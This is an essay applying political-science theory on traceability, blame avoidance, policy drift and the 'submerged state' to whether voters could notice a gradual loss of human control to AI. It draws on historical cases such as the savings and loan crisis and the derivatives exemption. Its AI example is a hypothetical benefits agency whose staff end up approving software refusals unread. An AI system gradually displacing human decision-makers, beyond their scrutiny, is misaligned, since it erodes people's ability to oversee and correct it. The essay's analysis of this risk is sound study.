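# Traceability, the submerged state and whether voters could see a gradual loss of human control to AI

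## When can a voter trace an effect to a politician's decision?

Voters can compare what the candidates say they will do, which political scientists call prospective voting, or judge what has happened under the people in office and vote to keep or remove them, which is called retrospective voting. Retrospective voting requires much less knowledge. Citizens rarely know how their representatives vote on the hundreds of issues before Congress (Clinton and Tessin 2008), but someone who has never read a bill can still tell that prices have gone up or that the local hospital has closed. Politicians who expect to be judged on outcomes have a reason to avoid bad ones. But this works only if voters connect an outcome with someone who helped cause it. If they punish the wrong person, or nobody, the politicians who caused the trouble lose no votes for it.

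A gradual loss of human control to artificial intelligence (AI) would be a hard case for this kind of voting. People would slowly become less able to steer their institutions as AI took over more of the work and the decisions, with no single moment of takeover. Officials would contribute through permissive decisions, which are choices to allow, exempt, fund or leave unregulated the handing of decisions to AI, including choices not to act. For example, a legislature might let a benefits agency use software to recommend which claims to refuse. At first, the staff might check every recommendation. Ten years later, with half the staff and twice the claims, they might approve nearly all of them unread, and nobody at the agency could explain why it refuses people. A claimant refused in the tenth year would have to trace the refusal to the software, the software to the legislature's permission,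 and the permission to a person on the ballot. It is unclear whether enough voters could do this for politicians to care. The relevant theory comes from research on much older subjects, such as tariffs, taxes and pensions.

### Arnold's conditions and Pierson's restatement

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold set out the theory in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). He wanted to explain why the US Congress sometimes passes laws that favor small organized groups and sometimes passes laws that favor the wider public at those groups' expense. *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010), a reader's summary of the book, describes the three sets of people in his explanation. Citizens form preferences about policies, partly from the proposals and partly from their effects. Legislators estimate those preferences and the chance that citizens will act on them at the next election. Coalition leaders, who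 assemble a majority for a bill, then shape the bill and the procedure around the estimates they expect legislators to make.

For a citizen to reward or punish a particular legislator for an effect, three things have to happen:

1. The citizen notices the effect.
2. The citizen connects it with a government action, such as a law.
3. The citizen connects that action with something the legislator did, such as a recorded vote or work in a committee.

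Arnold's word for the last two connections is traceability.

Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) restated this in terms adopted by researchers on policy feedback (the effect of existing policies on later politics). The first condition becomes visibility, which means that voters experience an outcome distinct enough to make them ask what caused it. Traceability then requires that people can link the outcome to government policy, and that they can link the policy to someone who deserves the credit or the blame. Policies often meet the first requirement but not the second.

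Pierson's main point is that a policy's visibility and traceability can both vary independently of its actual impact. Two taxes of the same size, for example, can differ greatly in how many people know they pay them. An income tax appears on a payslip, while an indirect tax is included in the price of goods. Pierson draws on Harold Wilensky's argument that governments relying on indirect taxes can therefore keep total taxation higher without a revolt. Pierson also cites the historian Paul Kennedy on the struggle between Britain and France from 1660 to 1815. Britain's taxes were more regressive than France's, yet the public seems to have resented them less. Many of the duties were hidden in the prices of a few basic products or appeared to fall on foreigners, and Britain had nothing like France's large body of tax farmers and collectors. On Kennedy's account, this helped the smaller country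 raise more money with less discontent. It is unclear how much this contributed to Britain's victory, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

Hamel (2024), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, states that traceability depends on whether recipients perceive government to be responsible, whether or not it is. So a voter can complete all three steps and still credit or blame the wrong politician. High traceability doesn't rule out this misattribution, because an explanation that is easy to follow can still be false.

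### What people notice

Arnold's examples of effects that people notice include "10 percent inflation, losing one's job, paying a new tax" (quoted in Hamel). By contrast, even people who buy bread constantly would probably not notice if a policy change made it a few cents cheaper.

Between those extremes, four things make a citizen more likely to notice an effect: its magnitude, its timing, the citizen's proximity to other people affected, and an instigator who raises the alarm. Two summaries, *R. Douglas Arnold* and Wikisum's *Arnold*, give the same list, though the second is a set of graduate-student notes that its archivist does not vouch for.

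Voters mostly judge the size of an effect in relative terms. Wikisum gives the example of a proposed gasoline tax of ten cents a gallon, which was modest but met a furious reaction, presumably because drivers compared it with the price of a gallon rather than their yearly income. Benefits are also easier to see when they reach a concentrated group all at once than when they are spread thinly over many people at irregular intervals.

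Proximity depends on whom people talk to. People notice a recession when a neighbor loses a job. Pierson contrasts homeowners near a toxic dump, or dairy farmers, with people whose disability payments have been cut. The homeowners live near each other and the farmers share a trade, so they can learn that others have the same problem. The disability recipients may each have lost far more, but they mostly don't know one another, and each can mistake the cut for a personal misfortune or a clerical error.

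The instigator can make up for the other three factors. Both summaries give Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, as the typical example: someone with the motive and the skill to tell people that they have a stake in something they had not thought about. A good instigator can also use a single speech or news story to describe the effect, identify the law behind it and name those who voted for it, so that people don't have to trace it themselves. Whether such a person exists for a given issue is partly luck.

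Some policies generate their own publicity. The decision by NASA, the US space agency, to build a crewed shuttle rather than use uncrewed alternatives drew public attention to individual flights. The agency's supporters hoped to gain from this attention, but it gravely damaged NASA's reputation when the Challenger was lost. Pierson contrasts this with the huge subsidies that many countries give through their tax codes. Those subsidies escape the yearly scrutiny that legislators give to ordinary spending, and they never produce events that would make the evening news.

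Two kinds of effect that matter for a slow loss of control are especially easy for voters to miss. One is a benefit that never arrives. *R. Douglas Arnold* gives an example from the energy policy of the 1970s. Early deregulation could have given American consumers lower prices, but they did not notice the missed opportunity. Price controls on oil and gas, an unintended result of a law, then proved very hard to remove because removing them meant a large and immediate rise in prices, even though the long-term benefits were high.

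The other is a change in who runs a service that otherwise goes on much as before. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, describes what followed the Medicare Modernization Act of 2003. Medicare is the US public health insurance program for older people. The act added a prescription drug benefit available only through private insurance plans, and it strengthened the incentives to leave traditional Medicare for private managed care. Politicians argued over whether this would change how older Americans thought about government and markets. Kimberly Morgan and Campbell compared people who joined the private plans with people who did not, before and after the change. They found no shift in views on government's responsibility for health insurance, on funding for traditional Medicare or on privatizing other programs.

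Campbell suggests that many older people may not have perceived any change in government's role. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. People could have noticed the change and not minded. Campbell also points out that political attitudes tend to come from early upbringing and group loyalties, which a new insurance card is unlikely to alter. The case does show that officials can move much of a program's administration out of government hands without a visible reaction from the people who depend on it.

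### Why early effects are easier to trace than late ones

People who notice an effect may still struggle to trace it to a decision many steps earlier. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* quotes Arnold's view that political calculation depends on the "nature of the causal chain that links a policy instrument with its policy effects". The chain is the series of steps between a decision and an effect that people feel. Citizens pay far more attention to effects near the start of the chain (early-order effects) than to those further along (later-order effects).

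An effect is harder to trace when many steps separate it from the decision, because other things can influence the outcome at each step, which adds rival explanations. Time also passes, so memories fade, majorities change and some of the people who made the decision retire. Pierson gives examples of both short and long chains. The legality of abortion directly affects a pregnant woman's options, and the level of pension benefits directly affects the finances of the old. Education policy may well affect a country's economic competitiveness, but it does so through schools, graduates, employers and export markets, over decades. A voter worried about competitiveness has no particular reason to think of a school reform from the 1990s.

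The causal chain from a policy to its effects can be short for one group and long for another. In Pierson's example, a producer sees a direct link between the tariff on competing imports and the firm's own profits. For consumers, the tariff raises the cost of the import, domestic makers can then charge more, and wholesalers and shops pass some of this on. The final price also reflects wages, rent, fuel and the exchange rate, so consumers may well dislike it but are unlikely to blame trade policy. As a result, producers lobby and vote on the tariff, while the consumers who pay for it don't.

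The tariff is an imperfect illustration of chain length, because magnitude and proximity would make producers more active than households even if both chains were equally short. A tariff worth millions to a firm may cost a household a few dollars, and producers share an industry and usually an association with paid staff who follow trade bills. Differences in chain length, magnitude and proximity tend to occur together in real policies, which is one reason it is hard to measure the effect of traceability alone.

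The length of a causal chain can also vary with how people construct it. Pierson notes Arnold's concession that constructing these chains is a "subjective process", probably complicated and different from one culture to another. An opposition politician who says "they taxed imports and your washing machine went up" has shortened the chain to one step for anyone who believes it. Governments would rather have long chains between their decisions and the costs, and they often design policies so that benefits come early through a short chain and costs come late through a long one.

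### Finding someone to blame

Voters who trace an effect to government sometimes still cannot trace it to a particular politician or party. Pierson cites the collapse of the American savings and loan institutions, which cost the US Treasury enormous sums. The legislative history was so intricate that even furious taxpayers had practically no way of knowing which politicians to hold accountable. Budget deficits in the 1960s were hard to trace for a simpler reason. As *R. Douglas Arnold* recounts, Congress voted separately on tax cuts and spending increases and never on the budget as a whole, so members could produce a deficit without any of them having voted for one. When an outcome results from many small decisions, a voter can look up every roll call without finding a single vote that caused it.

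Similarly, Hamel observes that when Democratic and Republican leaders both back a policy, its beneficiaries cannot vote with it in mind, because neither choice on the ballot rewards or punishes it. Pierson thinks this second test depends much more on policy design in a system like the American one, where it is often unclear who is accountable, than elsewhere. When one party controls both the government and the legislature, voters can at least start by asking whether that party was responsible.

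Delegation puts another person between the politician and the effect. In *Discounting Accountability*, Stephanopoulos (2016) gives the example of a badly handled natural disaster. The president can dismiss the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency at will, and Stephanopoulos asks whether voters therefore punish the president more harshly for the agency's failures than they would if it were independent. They should if blame follows control, but that requires voters to know, or at least sense, whether the president can fire the agency's head.

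How much this matters depends on how a voter chooses between candidates. Arnold distinguished four voting rules, two forward-looking and two backward-looking. The table follows the account in *R. Douglas Arnold*.

| Rule | What the voter judges | What the voter has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Party position | The parties' stands on issues | Where the parties stand |
| Candidate position | The candidates' own stands | Some of a candidate's positions, or that the rival's are worse |
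| Party performance | Conditions under the party in power | Whether things are getting better or worse, and which party governs |
| Incumbent performance | The legislator's own part in good or bad effects | The effect, the government action behind it, and what the legislator did |

Only the last rule requires voters to trace the full chain. A voter who follows the party performance rule can skip most of it and vote against the party in charge because things have got worse. If different parties hold the presidency and Congress, such voters usually look to the president's party. Voters can therefore still punish a government when the causal chain is long, for example by removing it over a recession that none of them could explain.

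Voters need little information to use the party performance rule, but it gives individual legislators little reason to act. One legislator among hundreds can do very little about the party's overall record, so a legislator who faces party-minded voters gains almost nothing by helping to improve it. When the party's interest conflicts with the legislator's own, the legislator will put their own first. The rule puts pressure on presidents and party leaders, and that pressure concerns general conditions rather than particular decisions. This is a serious limitation for permissive decisions about AI. If both parties had spent ten years allowing agencies to hand over their work to AI, voters using the rule would punish whichever party was in power when people finally noticed, and elect the other, which had allowed the same thing.

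### An example with invented numbers

The conditions compound quickly, and arithmetic shows how quickly. Take the voters whom a policy affects. Some fraction notice the effect, a fraction of those link it to government, and a fraction of those go on to link the government action to the right politician or party. The share who complete the chain is the product of the three:

P(trace) = P(notice) × P(government | notice) × P(politician | notice and government)

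The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the probability that a voter links the effect to government given that the voter has noticed it. Every number that follows is made up.

A new payroll tax that one party passed on a recorded vote has a short chain, and it shows up in the next month's pay. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, their product is 0.58, so more than half of the people who pay the tax know who passed it. The earlier example of the benefits agency and its software has a long chain. If its probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the product is 0.036. Out of 100 affected voters, 60 notice that something is wrong, 18 of those connect it with a government decision, and about four of those identify the people who made it.

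The short chain's total is sixteen times the long chain's. Noticing accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the two traceability tests account for the remaining factor of nearly 11. On these numbers, a campaign that made every claimant aware of the problem would raise the long chain's total only from 3.6 percent to 6 percent. The middle figure of 0.3 is less pessimistic than it may look. If three intermediate steps separate the effect from the law, and people get each one right two times out of three, about 30 percent reach the law.

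The arithmetic counts only voters who trace the effect correctly. Some of the other 96 voters in the long chain will blame the wrong person, such as the clerk at the counter or a governor who took office last year, and that blame can move votes too. A voter who traces an effect to a politician may still vote for that politician, who may be right about everything else the voter cares about. Voters who judge the party in power can act without the middle steps, as described above.

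The most important omission is that voters trace effects together rather than independently, when an instigator or a scandal reveals the connection to everyone at once. An average of 3.6 percent could therefore describe very different prospects for a politician. It could mean that 3.6 percent of affected voters make the connection in every election, or that 36 percent make it in one election out of ten and nobody does in the other nine.

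### Why legislators worry about voters who are not paying attention

Arnold divided the public, on any given issue, into attentive and inattentive publics. Attentive publics know that the issue is on the agenda, know the alternatives and have a view. Inattentive publics have no firm view, but they have potential preferences, which they would form if somebody brought the issue to their attention. A legislator who ignores these preferences takes a risk, because an opponent can use a vote that no one notices today in an advertisement two years from now.

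So the legislator has to make an estimate, which Wikisum breaks into steps. The legislator first identifies all the publics, attentive and inattentive, that might care about a policy. The legislator then estimates which way each leans and how strongly, including potential preferences, and how likely those potential preferences are to become real ones. Finally, the legislator weights the groups by size and gives extra weight to loyal supporters. In practice, the legislator probably asks how a hostile challenger would portray a particular vote, rather than working through a formal calculation.

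This can restrain a legislator even when tracing is rare, as the invented numbers show. Suppose 20,000 voters in a district feel the effect of the long chain, each one who traces it abandons the incumbent, and the incumbent would otherwise win by 5,000 votes. If 3.6 percent trace the effect at every election, the incumbent loses 720 votes each time and can always ignore the matter. If 36 percent trace it in one election out of ten, the average loss is the same, but the incumbent loses 7,200 votes in that one election and therefore loses the seat. A cautious politician will worry about the second case but not the first, and cannot know in advance which applies.

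Expected traceability therefore matters before any harm has occurred, because legislators act on a guess about what voters might later be able to trace. That guess restrains them more on some votes than on others. According to *R. Douglas Arnold*, legislators are most wary of policies that put large, direct, early-order costs on their constituents. They are most willing to serve an organized group when the issue matters a great deal to the group and is unlikely to stir up anyone else. A request from software suppliers to exempt their product from a rule, where any cost to the public is diffuse and years away, would fit the second description rather well.

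Under the candidate position rule, voters can also punish a politician for a position before it has had any effect. If a policy's aims are popular, citizens may take a vote against the policy as a vote against its aims, even if the policy would not have achieved them. For example, a legislator who opposes software meant to clear a backlog of claims risks seeming to oppose clearing the backlog. Legislators might then face short-run pressure to permit such software, with only a remote and uncertain penalty for doing so.

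Potential preferences may not restrain legislators as much as Arnold supposed. They can do so only if somebody alerts voters when something goes wrong. Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight, in which citizens rely on interested parties to raise the alarm instead of watching their representatives themselves. Clinton and Tessin looked for it and found "little evidence of its presence", although other scholars often appeal to it. That counts against the theory, but it is hard to say by how much. Alarms will be rare if legislators avoid the votes that would set them off, but also if there is no threat to deter them. Telling these explanations apart requires studying how legislators behave when traceability changes, and *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* notes that the claim has had little empirical attention.

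Voting records don't show all of this restraint, because proposals that might anger the public if anyone drew attention to them may never reach the floor. The records also omit decisions to allow something by doing nothing. A legislator who lets the benefits agency keep using its software has no vote to defend, and needs only to judge how likely it is that someone will ask, ten years later, who could have stopped it.

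## How do politicians make effects hard to trace, including the effects of not acting?

Legislators who worry that voters might later trace effects back to them can vote more carefully. They can also make those effects harder to trace, and political scientists have described several ways they do this.

### Why blame matters more than credit

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about escaping blame for unpopular results than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to negativity bias among voters, who react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains of the same size.

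Suppose a reform takes $100 a year from each of 10,000 people in a district and gives $150 a year to each of 10,000 others. Suppose also that losing a dollar moves votes twice as strongly as gaining one. The district gains $500,000 a year overall, but the reform loses its sponsor votes because each loser's $100 counts as $200, against each winner's $150. In general, a reform loses its sponsor votes whenever the loss, multiplied by the weight voters give to losses relative to gains, exceeds the gain.

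Psychologists who study gambles for money have often found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, though that ratio was measured on small bets and may not apply to elections. A more ordinary reason to expect the bias is that people know exactly what they had when they lose a benefit but have to trust a promise when they stand to gain one.

According to Weaver, politicians keep awkward choices off the agenda, pass the decision to someone else, find a scapegoat, or switch to the popular side once they see which it is. Some give up discretion even when using it would have won them credit, which is hard to explain if they mainly want credit.

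### Four techniques

Arnold used the term "procedural strategies" for maneuvers that make it easier or harder for an instigator to rouse inattentive voters. A common one is the omnibus bill, which puts many measures to a single vote. A member who votes for it can point to whatever is popular in the package, and a challenger cannot show that the member would have backed the unpopular parts alone. In 1981, for example, President Reagan's allies in Congress combined cuts to many programs in one bill, so members mostly avoided separate votes on each cut. Wikisum lists those cuts among the measures that could not have passed without procedural strategies, along with gasoline rationing, the deregulation of oil and gas, and tax reform. Omnibus bills can also include provisions that have little to do with their main purpose. The Congressional Research Service counted 27 substantive provisions in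 the omnibus spending act of 1998, on subjects from children's online privacy to fisheries.

Hiding a vote doesn't always work. Members of Congress have put their own pay raises into other bills, and in early 1989 a 51 percent raise was due to take effect unless Congress voted against it. Ralph Nader and radio hosts explained the arrangement to the public, and Congress voted the raise down in February. The arrangement could be described in a sentence, and everyone knew who would get the money.

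A second technique is indexation, which ties a benefit or a tax to a measure such as consumer prices so that it changes every year without a vote. In 1972 Congress voted to index Social Security pensions, with automatic increases from 1975. It had previously raised pensions by passing new laws, often in election years, and members could take credit for each one. With indexation, members gave up much of that credit but no longer had to choose regularly between disappointing pensioners and defending the cost. Pierson cites Weaver's argument that putting policies on "automatic" appeals to politicians because it makes outcomes harder to trace to particular people. Leaving a tax or benefit unindexed can also hide a decision. Until 1985 the federal income tax brackets did not move with prices, so inflation pushed people into higher brackets and raised their taxes without anyone voting for an increase.

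Politicians can also delay a policy's costs to voters. In 1983 Congress repaired Social Security's finances partly by raising the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. Members benefited at once from the program's improved finances, but the change did not affect anyone born before 1938, and the full two-year increase applies only to people born in 1960 or later. The House adopted the change on a recorded vote, 228 to 202, so anyone can look up who supported it. But the first people to wait until 67 for a full pension will do so in 2027, 44 years after the vote. Most of those members have long since left Congress, so voters can't use the record to vote against them.

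The fourth technique is to hand the decision to somebody else. Members of Congress had protected military bases in their own districts for years, even when they agreed that the country had too many. In 1988 they gave the choice to a commission, whose list would stand unless Congress rejected it as a whole. The commission recommended closing 86 bases. Members could then denounce the closure of a local base, vote against the list and lose, without having chosen which bases would close.

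Private firms can also make a policy's effects hard to trace. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, points out that American tax breaks for workplace benefits leave employers wide discretion over whether to offer benefits, which ones, and to whom. A worker whose company drops its health plan can easily blame the employer and has little reason to look into tax law.

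### When the decision is to leave things alone

In all four techniques somebody acts, even if only by voting for a formula. But a policy's effects can also change because the world changes while the law stays the same. Hacker calls this policy drift. The federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 until 1990, while consumer prices rose by nearly half. Minimum-wage workers took a large cut in real pay without any legislator voting for it.

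Hacker's own example starts with a clause that almost nobody noticed in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. The Act mainly concerned pensions, but the clause exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. At the time, most plans were run by insurers, who pooled the medical risks of many firms. Companies then rushed to set up their own plans, which escaped state rules and no longer shared risk with other firms. As more Americans went without insurance, the exemption hindered states' attempts to respond. To keep it, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the law, which was fairly easy given their lobbying strength, the complexity of the subject and the number of points at which a bill can be blocked.

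*Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) explains how bills die in Congress. A committee chair backed by a majority of the committee can usually keep a bill from reaching the floor, and the other chamber or a filibuster can stop one that does. So particular politicians are sometimes responsible when Congress fails to act, but voters can find little trace of what they did.

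An omission is harder to trace than an act. An act has a date, so people know where to start looking, and often a list of names. To blame someone for an omission, a voter has to imagine a law that never existed, believe that it would have helped, and work out who could have passed it. That could be every member of Congress and every president over many years, and each of them can truthfully say that they could not have passed it alone.

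Inaction leaves evidence when someone asks for action and is refused. McCarty, Poole and colleagues report in *Political Fortunes* that members of Congress introduced sixteen bills from 2000 to 2006 to curb predatory lending or otherwise protect borrowers. One passed the House, and none passed the Senate. Historians can use that record, but a homeowner facing foreclosure in 2008 was unlikely to know it existed.

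The hypothetical benefits agency would also be a case of drift. After ten years the statute's wording is unchanged, but the staff's checking has become a formality. The most important decision, never to revisit the permission, was not made on any particular date.

Hacker concedes that some drift is entirely inadvertent, but he thinks much of it results from deliberate blocking. How much is hard to tell, because successful blocking looks the same from outside as nobody having thought of the problem. Two American cases offer a better test, because in each of them officials made a permissive decision, someone warned them, and the consequences came years later.

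### Savings and loans, 1980 to 1989

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to make long-term, fixed-rate home loans. When interest rates jumped around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned. Romer and Weingast report that 85 percent of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts lost money in 1981. A federal insurance fund guaranteed the deposits, but it did not have enough money to repay depositors if the insolvent thrifts were closed.

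Congress loosened the rules instead. In March 1980 it lowered the capital that thrifts had to hold and raised the insured amount from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. The Garn–St Germain Act of October 1982 let thrifts make riskier investments and removed the limit on loan size relative to property value, so they could lend developers the full appraised value of a project. The industry's regulator cut the capital requirement from 5 percent to 3 percent and permitted accounting that made weak thrifts look healthy. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and preferred measures that would not immediately increase the deficit. The main one was forbearance, which meant leaving insolvent thrifts open.

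Forbearance was expensive because it gave the owners of insolvent thrifts an incentive to gamble. Suppose a thrift's debts exceed its assets by $10 million, and its owners can make a bet with a 30 percent chance of winning $30 million and a 70 percent chance of losing $30 million. On average, the bet loses $12 million. But if the owners win, they have a thrift worth $20 million, and if they lose, they are no worse off, because the insurer covers the depositors. The bet is therefore worth $6 million to them, while it raises the insurer's expected cost from $10 million to $28 million. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and hundreds of thrifts were in a position to do it.

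The table shows how the problem grew. The FDIC gives the figures for 1983, and Romer and Weingast give the rest.

| Date | Size of the problem as estimated or reported | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1983 | About $25 billion to close the insolvent thrifts | Left most of them open; the insurance fund held $6.3 billion |
| Late 1985 | Regulator asked Congress for $14–15 billion | Passed nothing for nearly two years |
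| 1987 | $50 billion | Provided $10.8 billion |
| 1989 | $200 billion | Passed a bailout |

President George H. W. Bush signed the bailout on August 9, 1989. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, later put the final cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. The total is about six times the 1983 figure, but delay did not cause all of the difference. A national commission calculated the 1983 figure ten years later, and some of the thrifts that eventually failed were still solvent in 1983.

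Voters could have judged this in November 1988, when experts already knew that the thrift industry was in serious trouble. But both parties had supported deregulation and forbearance, and both feared that a rescue would look like a bailout. McCarty and colleagues note that the presidential candidates hardly mentioned the subject. After the election, the press concentrated on Charles Keating, the head of a failed California thrift, and five senators who had met regulators on his behalf. All five were accused of doing favors for a donor rather than of loosening the law. John McCain won re-election in 1992 and his party's presidential nomination in 2008. John Glenn was also re-elected, and the other three did not run again.

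The clearest candidate for a politician whom voters punished for the 1982 act is Fernand St Germain, the House banking chairman whose name is on it. He lost his seat in November 1988, before the bailout but after ethics investigations that covered, among other things, his dealings with a lobbyist for the thrifts. Voters seem to have punished the apparent misconduct more than the statute. Jake Garn, the Senate sponsor, won easily in 1986 and later retired.

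Observers disagreed about how important the scandals were. The journalist James Ring Adams, in the Heritage Foundation's *The S&L Debacle*, argued that campaign money increasingly caused the mistakes made after 1985, the worst of which was the inadequate 1987 law. Romer and Weingast instead describe Congress's behavior as fairly routine, with members helping constituents deal with a regulator as they regularly do. Rabkin (1990), in *Micromanaging the administrative agencies*, draws on their work to warn that focusing on individual scandals may miss the central point. If they are right, the press gave voters people to blame while drawing attention away from the decisions that cost most of the money.

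The chain would have been hard to follow in any case. Curry and Shibut list ten causes that researchers have cited, including interest rates, regional slumps, a change in tax law, too few examiners and delays in funding. Even the size of the loss was unclear. Published figures ranged from under $100 billion to $500 billion, partly because some people added decades of interest to the amount borrowed.

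### Derivatives, 2000 to 2008

An over-the-counter derivative is a contract, negotiated privately rather than traded on an exchange, whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed regulating these contracts. The chairman of the Federal Reserve, the Treasury secretary and his deputy, and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission opposed the proposal, and it was never adopted.

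Two years later Congress wrote the hands-off policy into law with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most such contracts between large institutions from regulation. The House passed a stand-alone version by 377 to 4 in October 2000. McCarty and colleagues give that as the House vote on the act, but the final version passed in December as part of an omnibus spending act, which the House approved by 292 to 60 and the Senate without a recorded vote. President Clinton signed it on December 21.

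The omnibus act hid the final decision, since no member cast a separate vote on the text that became law. But the October vote suggests that few members thought they had anything to hide. Being nearly unanimous protected them better than the procedure did, because a voter who objected to the exemption would have had almost nobody else to vote for.

The costs appeared in September 2008. The insurer AIG had used derivatives to guarantee other firms' debts on an enormous scale, without the reserves to pay if many of those debts went bad together. The federal government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it, and later recovered the money with a profit. US unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, reported in 2013 that the lost output could exceed $10 trillion. Nobody knows how much of this the exemption caused,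 since the crisis also involved reckless mortgage lending, a housing bubble and banks with too little capital. The official inquiry, which had subpoena power and more than a year to work, called the 2000 law a key turning point, but its four Republican-appointed members dissented, and one of them blamed federal housing policy.

Voters who wanted to punish someone in 2008 mostly punished the party that held the White House. That was a reasonable verdict on the previous eight years but a poor one on the derivatives law, which a Republican Congress had passed and a Democratic president had signed. By 2012 some of the blame for hard times had moved again. *Obama and the Economic Blame Game* (2012), which attacks the president, reports a newspaper poll from that July in which 34 percent of respondents said Obama was most to blame for the weak economy, 23 percent said Congress, 20 percent Wall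 Street and 18 percent George W. Bush. The question was about the slow recovery, so the answers don't show whom people blamed for the crash. Still, neither Bush nor Obama, who was then an Illinois state senator, held federal office when the derivatives exemption passed.

Nobody seems to have lost an election over the exemption itself. Clinton left office a month after signing it, and Phil Gramm, its leading supporter in the Senate, retired in 2002. Lawrence Summers, the deputy Treasury secretary who had helped to stop Born, may have suffered some damage to his career. He withdrew from consideration as head of the Federal Reserve in 2013, when several Democratic senators opposed him partly because of his record on deregulation. Those senators had the time and staff to trace a decision back fifteen years, and the Senate would have had to confirm him.

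### A cost that people saw at once

Reagan signed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act on July 1, 1988, after it passed both chambers with large majorities. The act limited what older Americans paid for hospital and doctors' bills and added coverage for prescription drugs. Congress made the beneficiaries pay for it through a small monthly premium and an income-related surcharge. The surcharge was 15 percent of a person's federal income tax, up to $800 for 1989.

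This law nearly reversed the usual order of early benefits and late costs. The surcharge applied from 1989, while the limit on doctors' bills was due in 1990 and the main drug benefit later still. Many of those who owed the most already had similar coverage from former employers. The charge was large, it had its own line in the tax calculation, and it came from a single recent law with recorded votes. Retired people also talked to one another, and lobbying groups sent them alarming letters. In August 1989 angry pensioners in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, a powerful committee chairman who had supported the act. In October the House voted 360 to 66 to repeal it, and the repeal became law in December, before most people had paid the surcharge.

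Seventeen months passed between the signing and the repeal, while the savings and loan laws took seven to nine years to produce a bailout and the derivatives exemption took nearly eight to produce its crisis. The contrast fits the theory well, but it isn't a clean test of traceability. Older people vote at high rates and have strong organizations, so angering them would have been dangerous even with a longer chain of causes between the law and its effects. Much of the anger was also misinformed. Only about 40 percent of beneficiaries would have owed any surcharge, and around one in twenty the maximum, but many others believed they would have to pay it. Members of Congress saw what might happen in 1990 and repealed the law first, so voters didn't have to remove many of them. This is how Arnold expected the threat of tracing to work.

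### Does it matter whether anyone meant to hide it?

One could object that much of this attributes cunning to people who were improvising. Some policies, such as education reform, have long causal chains because the world is complicated. According to the FDIC history, policymakers in the early 1980s did not foresee how their decisions would combine. The derivatives exemption also had a respectable purpose, since banks worried that courts might refuse to enforce existing contracts if they counted as illegal futures. Omnibus bills may also be a way for a divided Congress to get anything done. *Just How Unorthodox?* (Reynolds and Hanson, 2023) describes a continuing debate over whether departures from the textbook process are a decline in Congress's capacity or an adaptation that keeps it productive despite partisanship.

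I would give this objection a good deal of weight as a point about motives.

 It changes little for voters, though, who face the same long chain whether someone designed it or not.

Hiding costs can arguably serve the public, because Arnold's procedural strategies also help legislators defeat organized groups. In 1986 Congress removed many tax breaks that particular industries valued and used the money to lower rates generally. Its leaders tightly controlled amendments so that members would not have to defend each break separately. The base closures saved money because Congress avoided district-by-district votes, which would have protected the bases. When high-income retirees got the Medicare act repealed, poorer retirees who would have owed no surcharge also lost the new coverage.

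However, politicians can insulate a decision from pressure without hiding it. The base-closing commission published its list, and anyone who lost a job at a base could find out which law had created the commission and who had voted for it. Customers of the thrifts had no comparable public record in 1983, when the government left hundreds of insolvent thrifts open and the cost did not yet appear in the budget.

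## How much of government do its own beneficiaries recognize?

Voters can fail to recognize help from government as well as harm. Governments give people large sums in ways that many recipients never connect with a public policy. Researchers can test this fairly directly by asking people what government help they think they have had, then asking about each program they might have used.

### The submerged state

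Suzanne Mettler, a political scientist at Cornell University, gave the name "submerged state" to US federal policies that subsidize or encourage the activities of private companies and individuals (Mettler 2010, *Reconstituting the Submerged State*). The most expensive examples are the tax breaks for mortgage interest, employers' health insurance and employers' retirement plans. Mettler's book *The Submerged State* developed the argument a year later.

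A tax break hides the government's role because the benefit comes as a smaller tax bill instead of a payment. Suppose a homeowner pays $10,000 a year in mortgage interest and has a 25 percent tax rate. Deducting the interest saves $2,500. If the Treasury instead collected the full tax and mailed the homeowner a check for $2,500, the household and the federal budget would end up in the same position, but the homeowner would see a government check rather than just a lower number on a tax form.

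Private companies can also hide government by standing between it and the recipient. Until 2010, banks made many of the student loans that the government guaranteed and subsidized, so a student could borrow on terms set by Congress and deal only with a bank. Employees with health insurance through work deal with an employer and an insurer. They pay no income tax on the employer's share of the premium, but most have probably never seen how much this saves them.

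*Why Americans Can't See Government*, Mettler's 2011 summary of the book, puts the social benefits in the tax code at $1.1 trillion a year, or about 7.4 percent of the American economy. Social Security cost about 5 percent, and so did Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurance program for people with low incomes) combined. The richest 15 percent of earners got over two-thirds of the value of the mortgage deduction, over half of the subsidy for retirement plans and nearly a third of the subsidy for health plans. Ezra Klein, writing in Washington Monthly, cites an estimate that abolishing every tax break for individuals would raise taxes by $931 for the bottom fifth and by almost $280,000 for the top 1 percent. The Earned Income Tax Credit is an important exception, because it goes to workers with low and moderate incomes.

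Both parties have helped build the submerged state. *Row! Row!*, Schmitt's review of Mettler's book, describes conservatives who would support benefits only if banks or insurers had a part in them, and lobbyists who preferred quiet compromises. Many Democrats liked tax credits because the credits polled well and nobody could call them "tax and spend".

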